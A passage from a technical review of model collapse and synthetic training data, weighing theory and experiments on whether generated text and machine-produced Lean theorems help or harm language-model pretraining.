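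When several models learn from one another, the source of the synthetic data matters more than its share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats the models as a network in which some generate data for others. A model collapses if its training data traces back, directly or through other models, to an unstable source, which is roughly a group of models with no steady supply of outside information. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can therefore remain stable if the model that produced the data is stable. This is closer to the way many developers use machine-generated theorems, since they often take them from a fixed generator instead of the model they are training.

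Developers normally accumulate data when they train on theorems too, adding generated theorems to Mathlib and existing web text. Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the realistic case for pretraining in general. They expect models trained this way to lose some rare material but not to suffer runaway growth in error.

### When more synthetic data stops helping

Even if error doesn't grow, it may stop falling. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study this with a learner that only memorizes, so it gives the right answer for every item in its training data and fails on all others. The items could be facts or skills, and, as is common in language, the item of rank *i* has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^β, with β greater than 1.

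With *T* real samples, this learner's error is roughly 1/*T*^*c*, where *c* = 1 − 1/β. A generator trained on *T*₀ real samples has seen items only down to a rank of about *T*₀^(1/β), and it can't produce the rest. A learner trained on *T* samples from this generator therefore has an error of roughly:

```
1/T^c + 1/T₀^c
```

More synthetic data reduces only the first term. For example, if β is 1.5, then *c* is 1/3, and a generator trained on a million real samples learns roughly the 10,000 most common items. Ignoring constant factors, a billion real samples would bring the learner's error down to 0.1%, but a billion synthetic samples from this generator would bring it down only to 1.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 1%. If each of ten successive generators learns from the one before, this limit rises to about 10%.

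A small amount of real data removes this limit. If 1% of the billion samples are real, the error falls to about 0.5%, because the 10 million real samples include rarer items. As the dataset grows, the error stalls and then falls again. This result conflicts with Xie and Hu (2026), who write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is generally considered irreversible. The result assumes that every question has a fixed answer, which is often true in mathematics. The recovery is weaker when answers are partly random, as in ordinary prose.

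The limit comes from the generator's training sample, so it doesn't apply to every theorem generator. A program that deduces theorems from axioms has no training sample and can derive statements that appear in no human text. Its inference rules and filters set different limits.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds more alarming: even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They again use linear regression, but in a single round with a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. If *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² is the average squared difference between the answers under the two rules, then for large datasets the error is approximately:

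```
σ²d/n + p²c²
```

The first term is the usual error from noise, and it shrinks as the number of examples, *n*, grows. The second term, which does not shrink, arises because the model learns an average of the two rules, weighted by their shares of the data. This average differs from the true rule by *p* times the difference between the two rules, and squaring this gives *p*²*c*².

A small share of synthetic data adds error, but the amount may be very small. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, while a share of 10% adds 0.01. At 1%, the ordinary error from noise exceeds the added error until the dataset has 10,000 examples per model parameter. Giving the synthetic examples less weight reduces the added error, but only a weight of zero removes it. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although this can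 reverse when a model is very large relative to its dataset.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded when data accumulates, and Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it does not fall to zero. These results are compatible, since an error that settles slightly above its starting point satisfies both.

For theorems, the important quantity is *c*², which is 0 if the synthetic answers follow the true rule. The extra error then vanishes, whatever the share of synthetic answers. A corpus of Lean theorems with accepted proofs comes close to this case, at least in terms of truth. Pairs of Lean and English statements do not, because a translator may make the same mistake every time, such as using natural-number subtraction for ordinary subtraction. If such mistakes behaved as in the formula, reducing their share from 8% to 3% would cut the harm about sevenfold. The theorem does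 not cover a corpus of true statements with the wrong mix of subjects, because it assumes that real and synthetic questions have the same distribution.

### Retraining with a verifier

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyze a loop in which a regression model generates answers, a verifier filters them, and the model trains on those that pass. The verifier has its own approximation of the correct weights, which the researchers call its "knowledge center". It accepts an answer if it is close enough to what this center predicts, and gives no feedback beyond yes or no.

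Yi and colleagues first prove when a single round of training on filtered answers improves a model. Filtering removes answers far from the verifier's center, which reduces the model's random error. It also pulls the model toward that center, adding systematic error if the center is wrong. The model improves if the verifier is accurate enough and enough answers pass.

If the number of accepted answers keeps growing, the model converges over many rounds to the verifier's center, whether or not that center is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

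Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's center is 10.2, and the model starts at 9.9. If each round removes 20% of the distance to the center, the model moves to 9.96, then 10.01, then 10.05, and eventually to 10.2. Its error falls from 0.1 to less than 0.01 in two rounds, then climbs to 0.2. A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would think the method was working.

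Without a verifier there is no such pull, and larger samples can only slow the model's random drift. But the long-run theorem assumes that the questions used in retraining follow fixed directions that don't interact, and that a single correct set of weights exists. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, allow random questions and give the model a perfect verifier, which accepts an answer if its error is below a threshold δ. Even with this verifier, lowering δ does not always produce a better model, because it leaves fewer examples to learn from. When training updates only some of the weights, the model's error can fall at first and then rise as δ decreases.

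The accepted answers may also contain little that is new to the model. If it gives nearly the same answer every time, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, and training on them changes little. Adding some random variation helps because the model then sometimes produces a better answer than its usual one. When the scale of this variation is much larger than both δ and the model's typical error, the main part of the error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to the fourth power of the ratio of δ to that scale. A ratio of one third reduces it by a factor of about 81, ignoring constants. Too much variation is harmful because few answers pass the verifier.

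Sheen and Zhou compare this variation to the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how random its output is. For a theorem prover, their result suggests that repeated attempts at a problem are useful mainly when they differ. If checking is strict enough and training updates all the weights, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

Real filters for translation are imperfect, as the tests of faithfulness showed. *Beyond Model Collapse* analyzes imperfect verifiers for a simple classification problem. According to Yi and colleagues, it finds a sharp transition between complete failure and perfect accuracy, which depends on how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect labels. In their own regression model, performance changes smoothly with the verifier's quality. There may therefore be no single level of accuracy above which a filter for translations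 becomes good enough.

A model may also be able to filter its own output. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that error grows exponentially in its setting without enough real data, but that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse even if all the data are synthetic. Preventing collapse is a weaker guarantee than convergence to the truth. The model would still keep a false theorem it was confident of, whereas Lean would reject the proof.

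### What a proof checker leaves unprotected

In Yi and colleagues' terms, Lean's center for validity is the truth, apart from rare flaws in the kernel. Repeated training on accepted proofs should therefore pull a prover toward valid reasoning. But Lean checks one proof at a time and does not steer the prover toward any particular mix of subjects or difficulty levels. The mix of accepted proofs depends on which statements the prover can prove.

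Suppose half the theorems in a corpus are easy and half are hard. A model trained on it generates new statements in the same proportions, and a prover succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it proves 400 easy ones and 50 hard ones, so if only proved statements are kept, 89% of them are easy. If the next model trains only on these and reproduces their mix, about 889 of its 1,000 statements are easy. The prover succeeds on about 711 of those and about 11 of the hard ones, so the easy share of the kept theorems rises to 98.5%.

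In general, each round multiplies the ratio of easy to hard theorems by the ratio of their pass rates:

```
(easy / hard) after = (easy / hard) before × (0.80 / 0.10)
```

The ratio grows from 1 to 8, 64 and then 512 over three rounds. Every theorem in the corpus remains valid, so the corpus has not collapsed if collapse is defined by false output, but it has almost completely collapsed if collapse is defined by the loss of rare items. The missing theorems are absent because the prover failed to find proofs for them, not because Lean rejected them as false.

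Accumulation slows this drift but does not stop it. The table assumes an original corpus of 1,000 theorems and 1,000 new statements per round.

| Training data for the next model | Easy share after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest accepted theorems only | 89% | 98.5% |
| Original corpus plus all accepted theorems | 62% | 70% |

If the pass rates never changed, the easy share in the second row would also approach 100%. The bound that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved does not rule this out, because it covers random noise in the answers, not a filter that favors one type of question.

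The process is less certain than the example suggests. A prover may improve on hard statements as it trains. If its pass rate on them rose to 40% in the second round, the share of easy statements would reach 94% instead of 98.5%. A developer can also reward the conjecturer for barely provable statements, as in the Self-play Theorem Prover, so that it does not just reproduce its training mix.

Expert iteration offers a simpler protection because it uses a fixed set of problems. Suppose the developer keeps at most one proof per problem, and each attempt at a hard problem has an independent 10% chance of success. With eight attempts per problem, the prover solves nearly all the easy problems and 57% of the hard ones, so 64% of the kept proofs are for easy problems. With 32 attempts, it solves 97% of the hard ones, and the easy share falls to 51%. Extra attempts can restore the balance, but only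 for problems the prover has some chance of solving.

The same imbalance arises outside mathematics. When Yi and colleagues filtered synthetic images of handwritten digits, they kept the best 10% of each digit so that the easiest digits to generate would not dominate. Even so, they suspect that their verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of images that were harder to generate. The equivalent for theorems would be quotas by subject or difficulty, but these require labels that Lean does not supply.

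### Whether deduction adds information

A more basic objection is that generated theorems cannot teach a model anything because they all follow from the axioms. Two results from information theory seem to support this. Under the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about its source. The other result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. If one program generates a billion theorems from a page of axioms, the complexity of the whole collection is at most that of the axioms and the program, plus a small constant.

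Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these results assume a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could derive any theorem from the axioms when needed, so a list of theorems would be useless to it. A real model cannot do this. For example, the rules of arithmetic imply that a certain 600-digit number is the product of two particular primes, but finding those primes may take an enormous amount of computation, even though checking them takes almost none.

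To make this precise, Finzi and colleagues give the learner a time limit and look for the program *P* that describes the data *X* most briefly. The total length has two parts:

```
length of P  +  average of log₂ 1/P(X)
```

Here *P*(*X*) is the probability that the program assigns to the data, so the second part, called time-bounded entropy, measures how unpredictable the data remain. The length of the best program, called epiplexity, measures how much structure a learner can extract within the time limit.

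Under this definition, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can tell apart from a truly random one. A generator that turns a 256-bit key into a million bits adds nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy, although the sequence contains only 256 bits by the classical measure. This refutes the objection in its general form. But the new information is useless for training, because a learner with limited time can't find any pattern in the sequence.

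The evidence for useful information comes mainly from experiments. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. All the rules are equally short, but their output varies greatly. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. Rule 30 produces output so irregular that the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept improving with more computing power.

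Generated theorems could resemble the output of any of these rules. Trivial identities such as *x* + 1 = *x* + 1 are like the output of rule 15. Theorems that state the outputs of a scrambling function on random inputs would be true but unpredictable, like the output of rule 30. The best corpus would resemble the output of rule 54, with new theorems that keep revealing patterns that help to predict others. Finzi and colleagues advise generating data with processes that have no simple and fast inverse, which counts against variants that only add a routine step to a known theorem.

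The amount of structure also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better once it had enough computing power, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Similarly, a prover that can quickly derive a family of theorems may gain little from seeing them, though a model that can't could still learn from them.

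Developers can roughly estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run by adding up how far the error at each step is above its final level. A corpus of trivial identities would score low because the error falls almost at once, and so would a corpus of random facts, because the error never falls. But Finzi and colleagues stress that a high score does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot of structure from plane geometry theorems and be no better at algebra.

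## Controlled experiments on training on model output

Experiments with real language models support the theory's main prediction. Models get worse when each one trains only on the previous model's output, and the damage is small or absent when the original data stay in the mix. Whether adding model-written text helps is less clear, because that depends on the kind of text and the measure of success. None of these experiments used formal theorems, though some used mathematical problems with exact answers.

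### Repeated rounds

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process with each new model.

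The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When later rounds used no original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real articles and doesn't reconcile this with the starting value of 20, so the figures show the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

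Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote repetitively about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. To test whether this kind of repetition was causing the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalized the models for repeating themselves, and perplexity doubled.

The design made collapse more likely by discarding the original text and by generating new text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out rare material from the start.

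Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the first choice by comparing replacement with accumulation in models they trained from scratch. Their original data was TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens. The table shows the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, all data kept | Round 4, newest data only | Round 10, newest data only |
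|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| – with less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

In the first row, replacement raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 in ten rounds. In the second row, the team lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, and perplexity reached about 19,000. Accumulation prevented the increase in both cases.

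To control for the amount of data, the team also made the newest synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The small GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18 in round 4. The larger dataset therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest.

Accumulation seems to improve the models, but this is weak evidence that the generated stories were useful, since a round-4 model trains on four times as much text as a round-1 model. A smaller version of the experiment, with a fifth of the stories, gives a better comparison. One pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three rounds of generated stories lowered the loss to 2.28, but making three passes over the originals instead lowered it to 1.99.

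GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original data was already synthetic. The experiment shows how to preserve what is in a dataset, whether people or models wrote it. A model can also have a low loss and still produce less varied output. When the same team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, but details such as glasses became rarer in the generated images.

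A very small share of original data can slow the decline. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on successive rounds of its own continuations of Wikipedia text. Mixing in 2% of the original text at every stage greatly reduced the damage.

### Tasks with exact answers

Researchers can count errors exactly in mathematical tasks. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), an early experiment of this type trained language models on their own logical expressions, which a program could check. The share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse.

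Dohmatob and colleagues used a task from *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023), in which a small transformer is given two whole numbers and predicts the largest number that divides both. The model learns to recognize one divisor after another and sorts the pairs by the divisors it has learned, so it gets a given answer either consistently right or consistently wrong. For example, a model given numbers in base 10 learns to recognize multiples of 2 and 5 but not of 7, so for 210 and 140 it answers 10 instead of 70.

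The team trained models on about 300 million correct examples and used them to answer new questions. It then trained new models with the same design on either these answers, including the mistakes, or correct ones. The table shows how many of the divisors up to 100 each model could identify. The number base matters because it determines which divisors are easy to see.

| Number base | Generator | New model, 1 billion generated answers | New model, 1 billion correct answers |
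|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 17 | 31 |

No model trained on generated data outperformed its generator, however much data it was given, as the theory of missing rare items predicts. But early in training, generated answers worked better than correct ones. After 60 million examples in base 1000, the model trained on generated answers had learned 22 divisors and the model trained on correct answers had learned 13, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that synthetic data was better. Dohmatob and colleagues think the generator's mistakes removed the hard cases and left a simpler pattern to learn.

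They also mixed the two kinds of data. In base 2023, models trained only on correct answers typically needed 530 million examples to learn a divisor that the generator hadn't learned. When half the answers were generated, models needed 1,140 million, about twice as many, as one would expect if the generated half contributed nothing. With 73% generated answers, none of the ten models learned a new divisor. The team suspects that it stopped these runs too early, at about 3 billion examples. Another possible reason is that once most answers are generated, the most common answer to a hard question is wrong.

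A short program can compute any greatest common divisor, so wrong answers would be easy to filter out. But every remaining example would have an answer the generator could already find. In base 10, no pair would have the answer 7 or 70. A model trained on this data would learn nothing about the missing divisors, even though every example was correct. A set of theorems that contains only what a prover can already prove has the same weakness, unless repeated attempts sometimes succeed on harder theorems.

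Such attempts helped in a second mathematical task, computing the eigenvalues of symmetric five-by-five matrices. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches space in certain directions. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 200,000 examples of this task, and it came within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When the team kept 50 candidate answers to each question, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate the model ranked highest was right only 19% of the time, so the model often produced a right answer but failed to rank it first.

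The team then used the model's single best guesses to train new models from scratch. Without a filter, even a model trained on 10 million generated examples, 50 times the original number, was worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier removed every answer that was off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect verifier was enough. The team tested verifiers that kept all the right answers and let through a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model still beat its generator when the verifier let through roughly half of the wrong answers. Since the generator was 20% accurate, about two thirds of the training answers would then have been wrong. The team's theory is stricter and, at that accuracy, requires the verifier to reject three quarters of the wrong answers.

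This tolerance probably doesn't extend to theorems. Most of the wrong eigenvalues were close, with the model coming within 2% of the right answer 67% of the time, and a model can learn a lot from answers that are slightly off. A false theorem may differ from a true one by a single symbol, but nothing in the training text shows that it is nearly right.

As in theorem proving, every question in both tasks has a definite answer that a program can check, but here the answers are short and need no argument. A more important difference is that the questions came from a random number generator, so they stayed equally varied throughout training. A conjecturer generates its own questions, which can become narrower over time. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the effect of wrong answers, but almost none about the effect of a shrinking range of statements.

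Balancing the training questions evenly may not fix a narrow range. Charton found that the transformer did worse when every greatest common divisor was equally common in its training data, because it failed to learn the small divisors. Quotas for theorems could have a similar drawback if a model needs many easy theorems before it can learn from hard ones.

Feng and colleagues also tested verification on news summaries, where no program can decide which answer is right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. The best selection method kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries, but selecting them required the human summaries.

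When there are no human summaries to compare with, another model has to judge. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones and less useful than Llama 2's own. The same problem could arise when a language model judges translations into Lean, since being better at a task does not make a model a better judge of another model's work.

### A single round at scale

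Pretraining developers usually have a fixed generator and a large corpus of human text, and need to decide how much generated text to add. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

They compared unfiltered web text with rephrased text and textbooks, both written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model rephrased web pages as either clear prose or questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

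With a large data budget, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not.

The best share of synthetic text was usually near 30% for rephrased prose. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs toward 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. These values are approximate because no shares between 20% and 50% were tested in this search.

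A larger generator did not always help. The team had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures that included the rephrased text. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better text than the smallest one, but the 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than the 8-billion one on questions and answers, and worse on prose. The training runs were short, at 5 billion tokens, and the finding may be specific to rephrasing, where the source page supplies the content. Size is likely to matter more for theorems, because a stronger prover can find proofs that a weaker one cannot.

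The experiment's design limits how far these results apply to mathematics. The team measured loss on 14 types of English text and on Wikipedia articles, and deliberately left out mathematics and code, so a corpus that greatly improved a model's proofs could look useless by this measure. The web text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain from rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer with a well-filtered corpus might gain less.

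Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*. They trained small models from scratch on 50 billion tokens, mixing human text in different proportions with Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection that includes many textbooks. Average perplexity rose with the synthetic share. On the first half of their test domains, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had an average perplexity of 21 when trained on human text alone and 52 when trained on synthetic text alone.

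The effect on mathematical text was smaller. Its perplexity was 10.8 with human text alone, between 10.8 and 11.8 for the three mixtures, and 17.3 with synthetic text alone. Moderate amounts of synthetic text did little harm to the model's predictions of mathematics but did not improve them.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of variety in the synthetic text. Measured with Llama 3, an independent model, nearly all the synthetic documents had a perplexity below 14, while human documents ranged from 1 to more than 100. Choosing the synthetic documents that most resembled human text did not fix the problem.

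They propose editing human text instead of replacing it. Their method finds tokens that a language model predicts with at least 99% confidence and resamples them from the model's predictions, leaving the rest unchanged. In continual pretraining, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on biomedical tasks from 38.8 to 40.9. On mathematical tasks the average rose only from 16.3 to 16.6, and the model still solved about one problem in a thousand on MATH, so this test is weak evidence of how the method affects mathematical ability. The method would need a further check if applied to Lean, because changing one token can invalidate a proof.

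The results of Zhu and colleagues are closer to those of Kang and colleagues than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Both teams found that textbook-style text alone is a poor substitute for human text. Kang and colleagues also found that small models benefit from very little of it, and the GPT-2 model was at the small end of the range of model sizes they studied. Most of the mixtures that helped in their study used rephrased text, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

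### Newer experiments and benchmark scores

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, seems to contradict both studies. It describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team trained three 600-million-parameter models with equal computing budgets, one on SYNTH alone, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational web documents. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

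The team attributes earlier failures with fully synthetic text to reliance on a single template, such as the textbook chapter. SYNTH therefore varies the question type, difficulty, supposed user and other features independently. It also includes arithmetic exercises built from about 3,000 templates, and each exercise has new numbers and a recomputed solution.

But the SYNTH corpus resembles the tests, as it consists largely of questions and answers and includes multiple-choice exercises. The two other models could not give valid multiple-choice answers until the team fine-tuned them on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. The team argues that the gap remaining after fine-tuning must reflect more than format. That is plausible, but those models still had very little practice with the format compared with a model trained on a whole corpus of it. Larger models also helped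 to write SYNTH, so part of the gain may be knowledge passed from a strong model to a weak one, which is not an option for developers of the strongest models.

Results from the company DatologyAI agree with this. Its 2025 paper, *BeyondWeb*, reports that models trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rephrased web text than on ordinary web text, as judged by 14 benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the rephrased text also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of Cosmopedia. This suggests that the decline Zhu and colleagues found was partly due to the collection they chose.

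*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic documents performed best. With a trillion training tokens, the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. But 25% was the highest share tested on the larger model, so its optimum may be higher. Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

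In the same experiments, perplexity on two collections of ordinary text kept falling as the amount of synthetic text grew, but scores on most question-answering benchmarks peaked and then declined. Using perplexity to choose the amount of synthetic text would therefore have led to adding too much for the model to do its best on most of those benchmarks.

### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the original data was kept. The steep declines occurred when each round discarded it. Developers who add theorems to a corpus normally keep the rest, so those declines are a poor guide to the effect of adding theorems. The best mixtures are also a poor guide for pretraining, where theorems would make up far less than 30% of the corpus. Shares of that size are realistic in continual pretraining and fine-tuning.

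The number of training rounds also matters. The large pretraining studies covered only one round, so they cannot rule out a gradual decline over several. Training on theorems from a fixed generator such as Alchemy also involves only one round, but a prover that trains on its own proofs goes through many, so errors can build up in its weights as well as its data. *SIGMA* (2026) separates these effects by restarting every round from the same base model in one version of its test and carrying the weights forward in the other.

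A rephrased page keeps the content of its source, while an invented chapter depends on what the generator knows and tends to write about. Mutated and translated theorems are closer to rephrased text, and a conjecturer's statements are closer to invented textbooks. The comparison with rephrasing is limited because the web offers a vast supply of pages to rephrase, whereas Alchemy made many variants of a single library. SYNTH is a closer parallel, since it drew about 100 versions from each passage, but those versions vary in far more ways than Alchemy's do.

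None of the large pretraining studies had a verifier as reliable as Lean. The eigenvalue experiment suggests that having such a verifier is a great advantage for theorems with accepted proofs. English translations and statements without proofs are more like the textbooks in this respect.

A fair test of a theorem corpus needs to measure both loss on general text and theorem-proving scores. A model trained on Lean theorems may prove more theorems even if it predicts ordinary English no better than before, or perhaps slightly worse. Loss on general text would not reflect that improvement, and a theorem-proving score could miss damage to the model's other abilities.

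## Controlled pretraining comparisons with theorems and other symbolic data

Few experiments measure how pretraining on generated theorems affects a model. In the most direct one, two models proved more of Mathlib's other theorems when they had first trained on mutated theorems from the library. In other experiments, logic exercises and simpler symbolic data improved reading comprehension and question answering, but mostly in very small models. None of the teams pretrained a large model with and without a large theorem corpus using equal compute, so the value of such a corpus is still unknown.

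### Mutated Mathlib theorems

Wu and colleagues tested Alchemy's theorems on two models, Llama-3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. They continually pretrained each model for one epoch on Mathlib and its mutated variants, then fine-tuned it on individual proof steps. Baseline models received only the fine-tuning. The paper doesn't give the size of the pretraining corpus in tokens, but if the theorems are about as long as LeanNavigator's, it is roughly 1.3 billion.

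The main test consisted of 1,659 Mathlib theorems. Each needs at least one premise (a known theorem used in the proof) that appears in none of the human-written training proofs. The team also varied the fine-tuning data, using Mathlib's proof steps either alone or with the roughly 60,000 steps that mutation had introduced. The table shows the share of test theorems proved.

| Continual pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-Coder |
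|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mathlib steps | 38.52% | 39.24% |
| Mathlib and variants | Mathlib steps | 42.19% | 41.65% |
| None | Mathlib and new steps | 41.95% | 42.92% |
| Mathlib and variants | Mathlib and new steps | 43.22% | 43.46% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of continual pretraining, which gained 61 theorems for Llama and 40 for DeepSeek-Coder. Adding 60,000 steps to the fine-tuning data without continual pretraining (third row) was a much smaller change but did about as well, gaining 57 theorems for Llama and 61 for DeepSeek-Coder. Once the fine-tuning data included those steps, continual pretraining on millions of theorems gained only 21 and 9 more, so the models seem to learn largely the same thing from both stages.

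The experiment also lacks an important control, a model continually pretrained on Mathlib alone. The first stage exposed the models to human-written theorems as well as generated ones, and the baseline models had no equivalent stage. Some of the 61 theorems may therefore be due to Mathlib or to more training on Lean.

The variants may also have made the test easier. Each variant applies a second Mathlib theorem to the first, so it may use some of the premises that are missing from the human-written training proofs. Wu and colleagues removed variants that appear in the test set, but they don't mention removing variants that use its unseen premises. If this explains the gain, the models learned how to use more of the library, which would help anyone proving theorems with Mathlib but isn't the same as reasoning better about unfamiliar material. On a random sample of Mathlib theorems, which doesn't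 require unseen premises, continual pretraining raised scores by only 1.5 points for Llama and 2.0 for DeepSeek-Coder. These small gains fit the explanation, but models can also solve more of that sample from memory, which leaves less room for improvement.

The paper makes 24 comparisons with and without continual pretraining, across both models, both test sets and several data mixtures, and scores were higher with it in 23. The exception is DeepSeek-Coder with `apply` variants only. When its fine-tuning data already included the `apply` steps, continual pretraining lowered its score from 41.17% to 40.51%, or by 11 theorems. A difference that small may be chance, and so may several of the smaller gains, because the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure, though many of the comparisons share a baseline and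 so aren't independent.

The gain was smaller on the competition problems of miniF2F. Llama solved 83 of 244 problems after fine-tuning on Mathlib alone and 89 with the full method. A difference of six problems is weak evidence that the full method helped, and the paper doesn't report how many problems both models solved. If the second model solved all 83 of the first model's problems and six more, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained 11 problems and lost five, the probability would be about 21%. In another test, six base models fine-tuned on the same Mathlib data solved between 79 and 92 problems, so the choice of base model made more difference than the generated theorems.

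Models trained on variants from one tactic used that tactic more. In successful miniF2F proofs, the share of `rw` rose from 16.1% to 18.8% after training on `rw` variants, and the share of `apply` rose from zero to 2.4% after training on `apply` variants. These shifts are small in absolute terms, since the percentages imply that each model's successful proofs contain about 120 to 130 tactics, which makes 2.4% three uses of `apply`. After training on both kinds of variant, the share of `rw` fell below its original level. Short competition proofs rely more on automated tactics such as `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that generating data for those tactics would help more.

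The team varied the number of new steps per tactic in the fine-tuning data from 7,500 to 3 million and settled on 30,000 because scores leveled off early. They report no such test for the pretraining corpus, so 600,000 variants might have done as well as 6 million with much less training compute.

Some later Lean models also train on generated theorems, mixed with other data. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1 billion Lean tokens, including conjectures and proofs from the Self-play Theorem Prover, Lean code from GitHub and examples of translation into Lean. Because these sources were mixed, it is impossible to tell from the finished model how much the conjectures contributed.

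### Logical derivations before language

Generated proofs may also be useful at the start of training. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a small model on simple logical proofs before it saw any ordinary text. Their generator uses 247 rules of inference and works backward from a goal. For example, the goal "*Q* or *P*" follows from three formulas: "*G* implies *Q*", "*F* implies *P*" and "*G* or *F*". The generator can then treat each of these as a new goal and look for formulas that imply it. When it stops, the formulas it hasn't expanded become the assumptions of a theorem, and the chain of rules becomes the proof. It also makes copies with the symbols renamed, so the model can't rely on particular letters.

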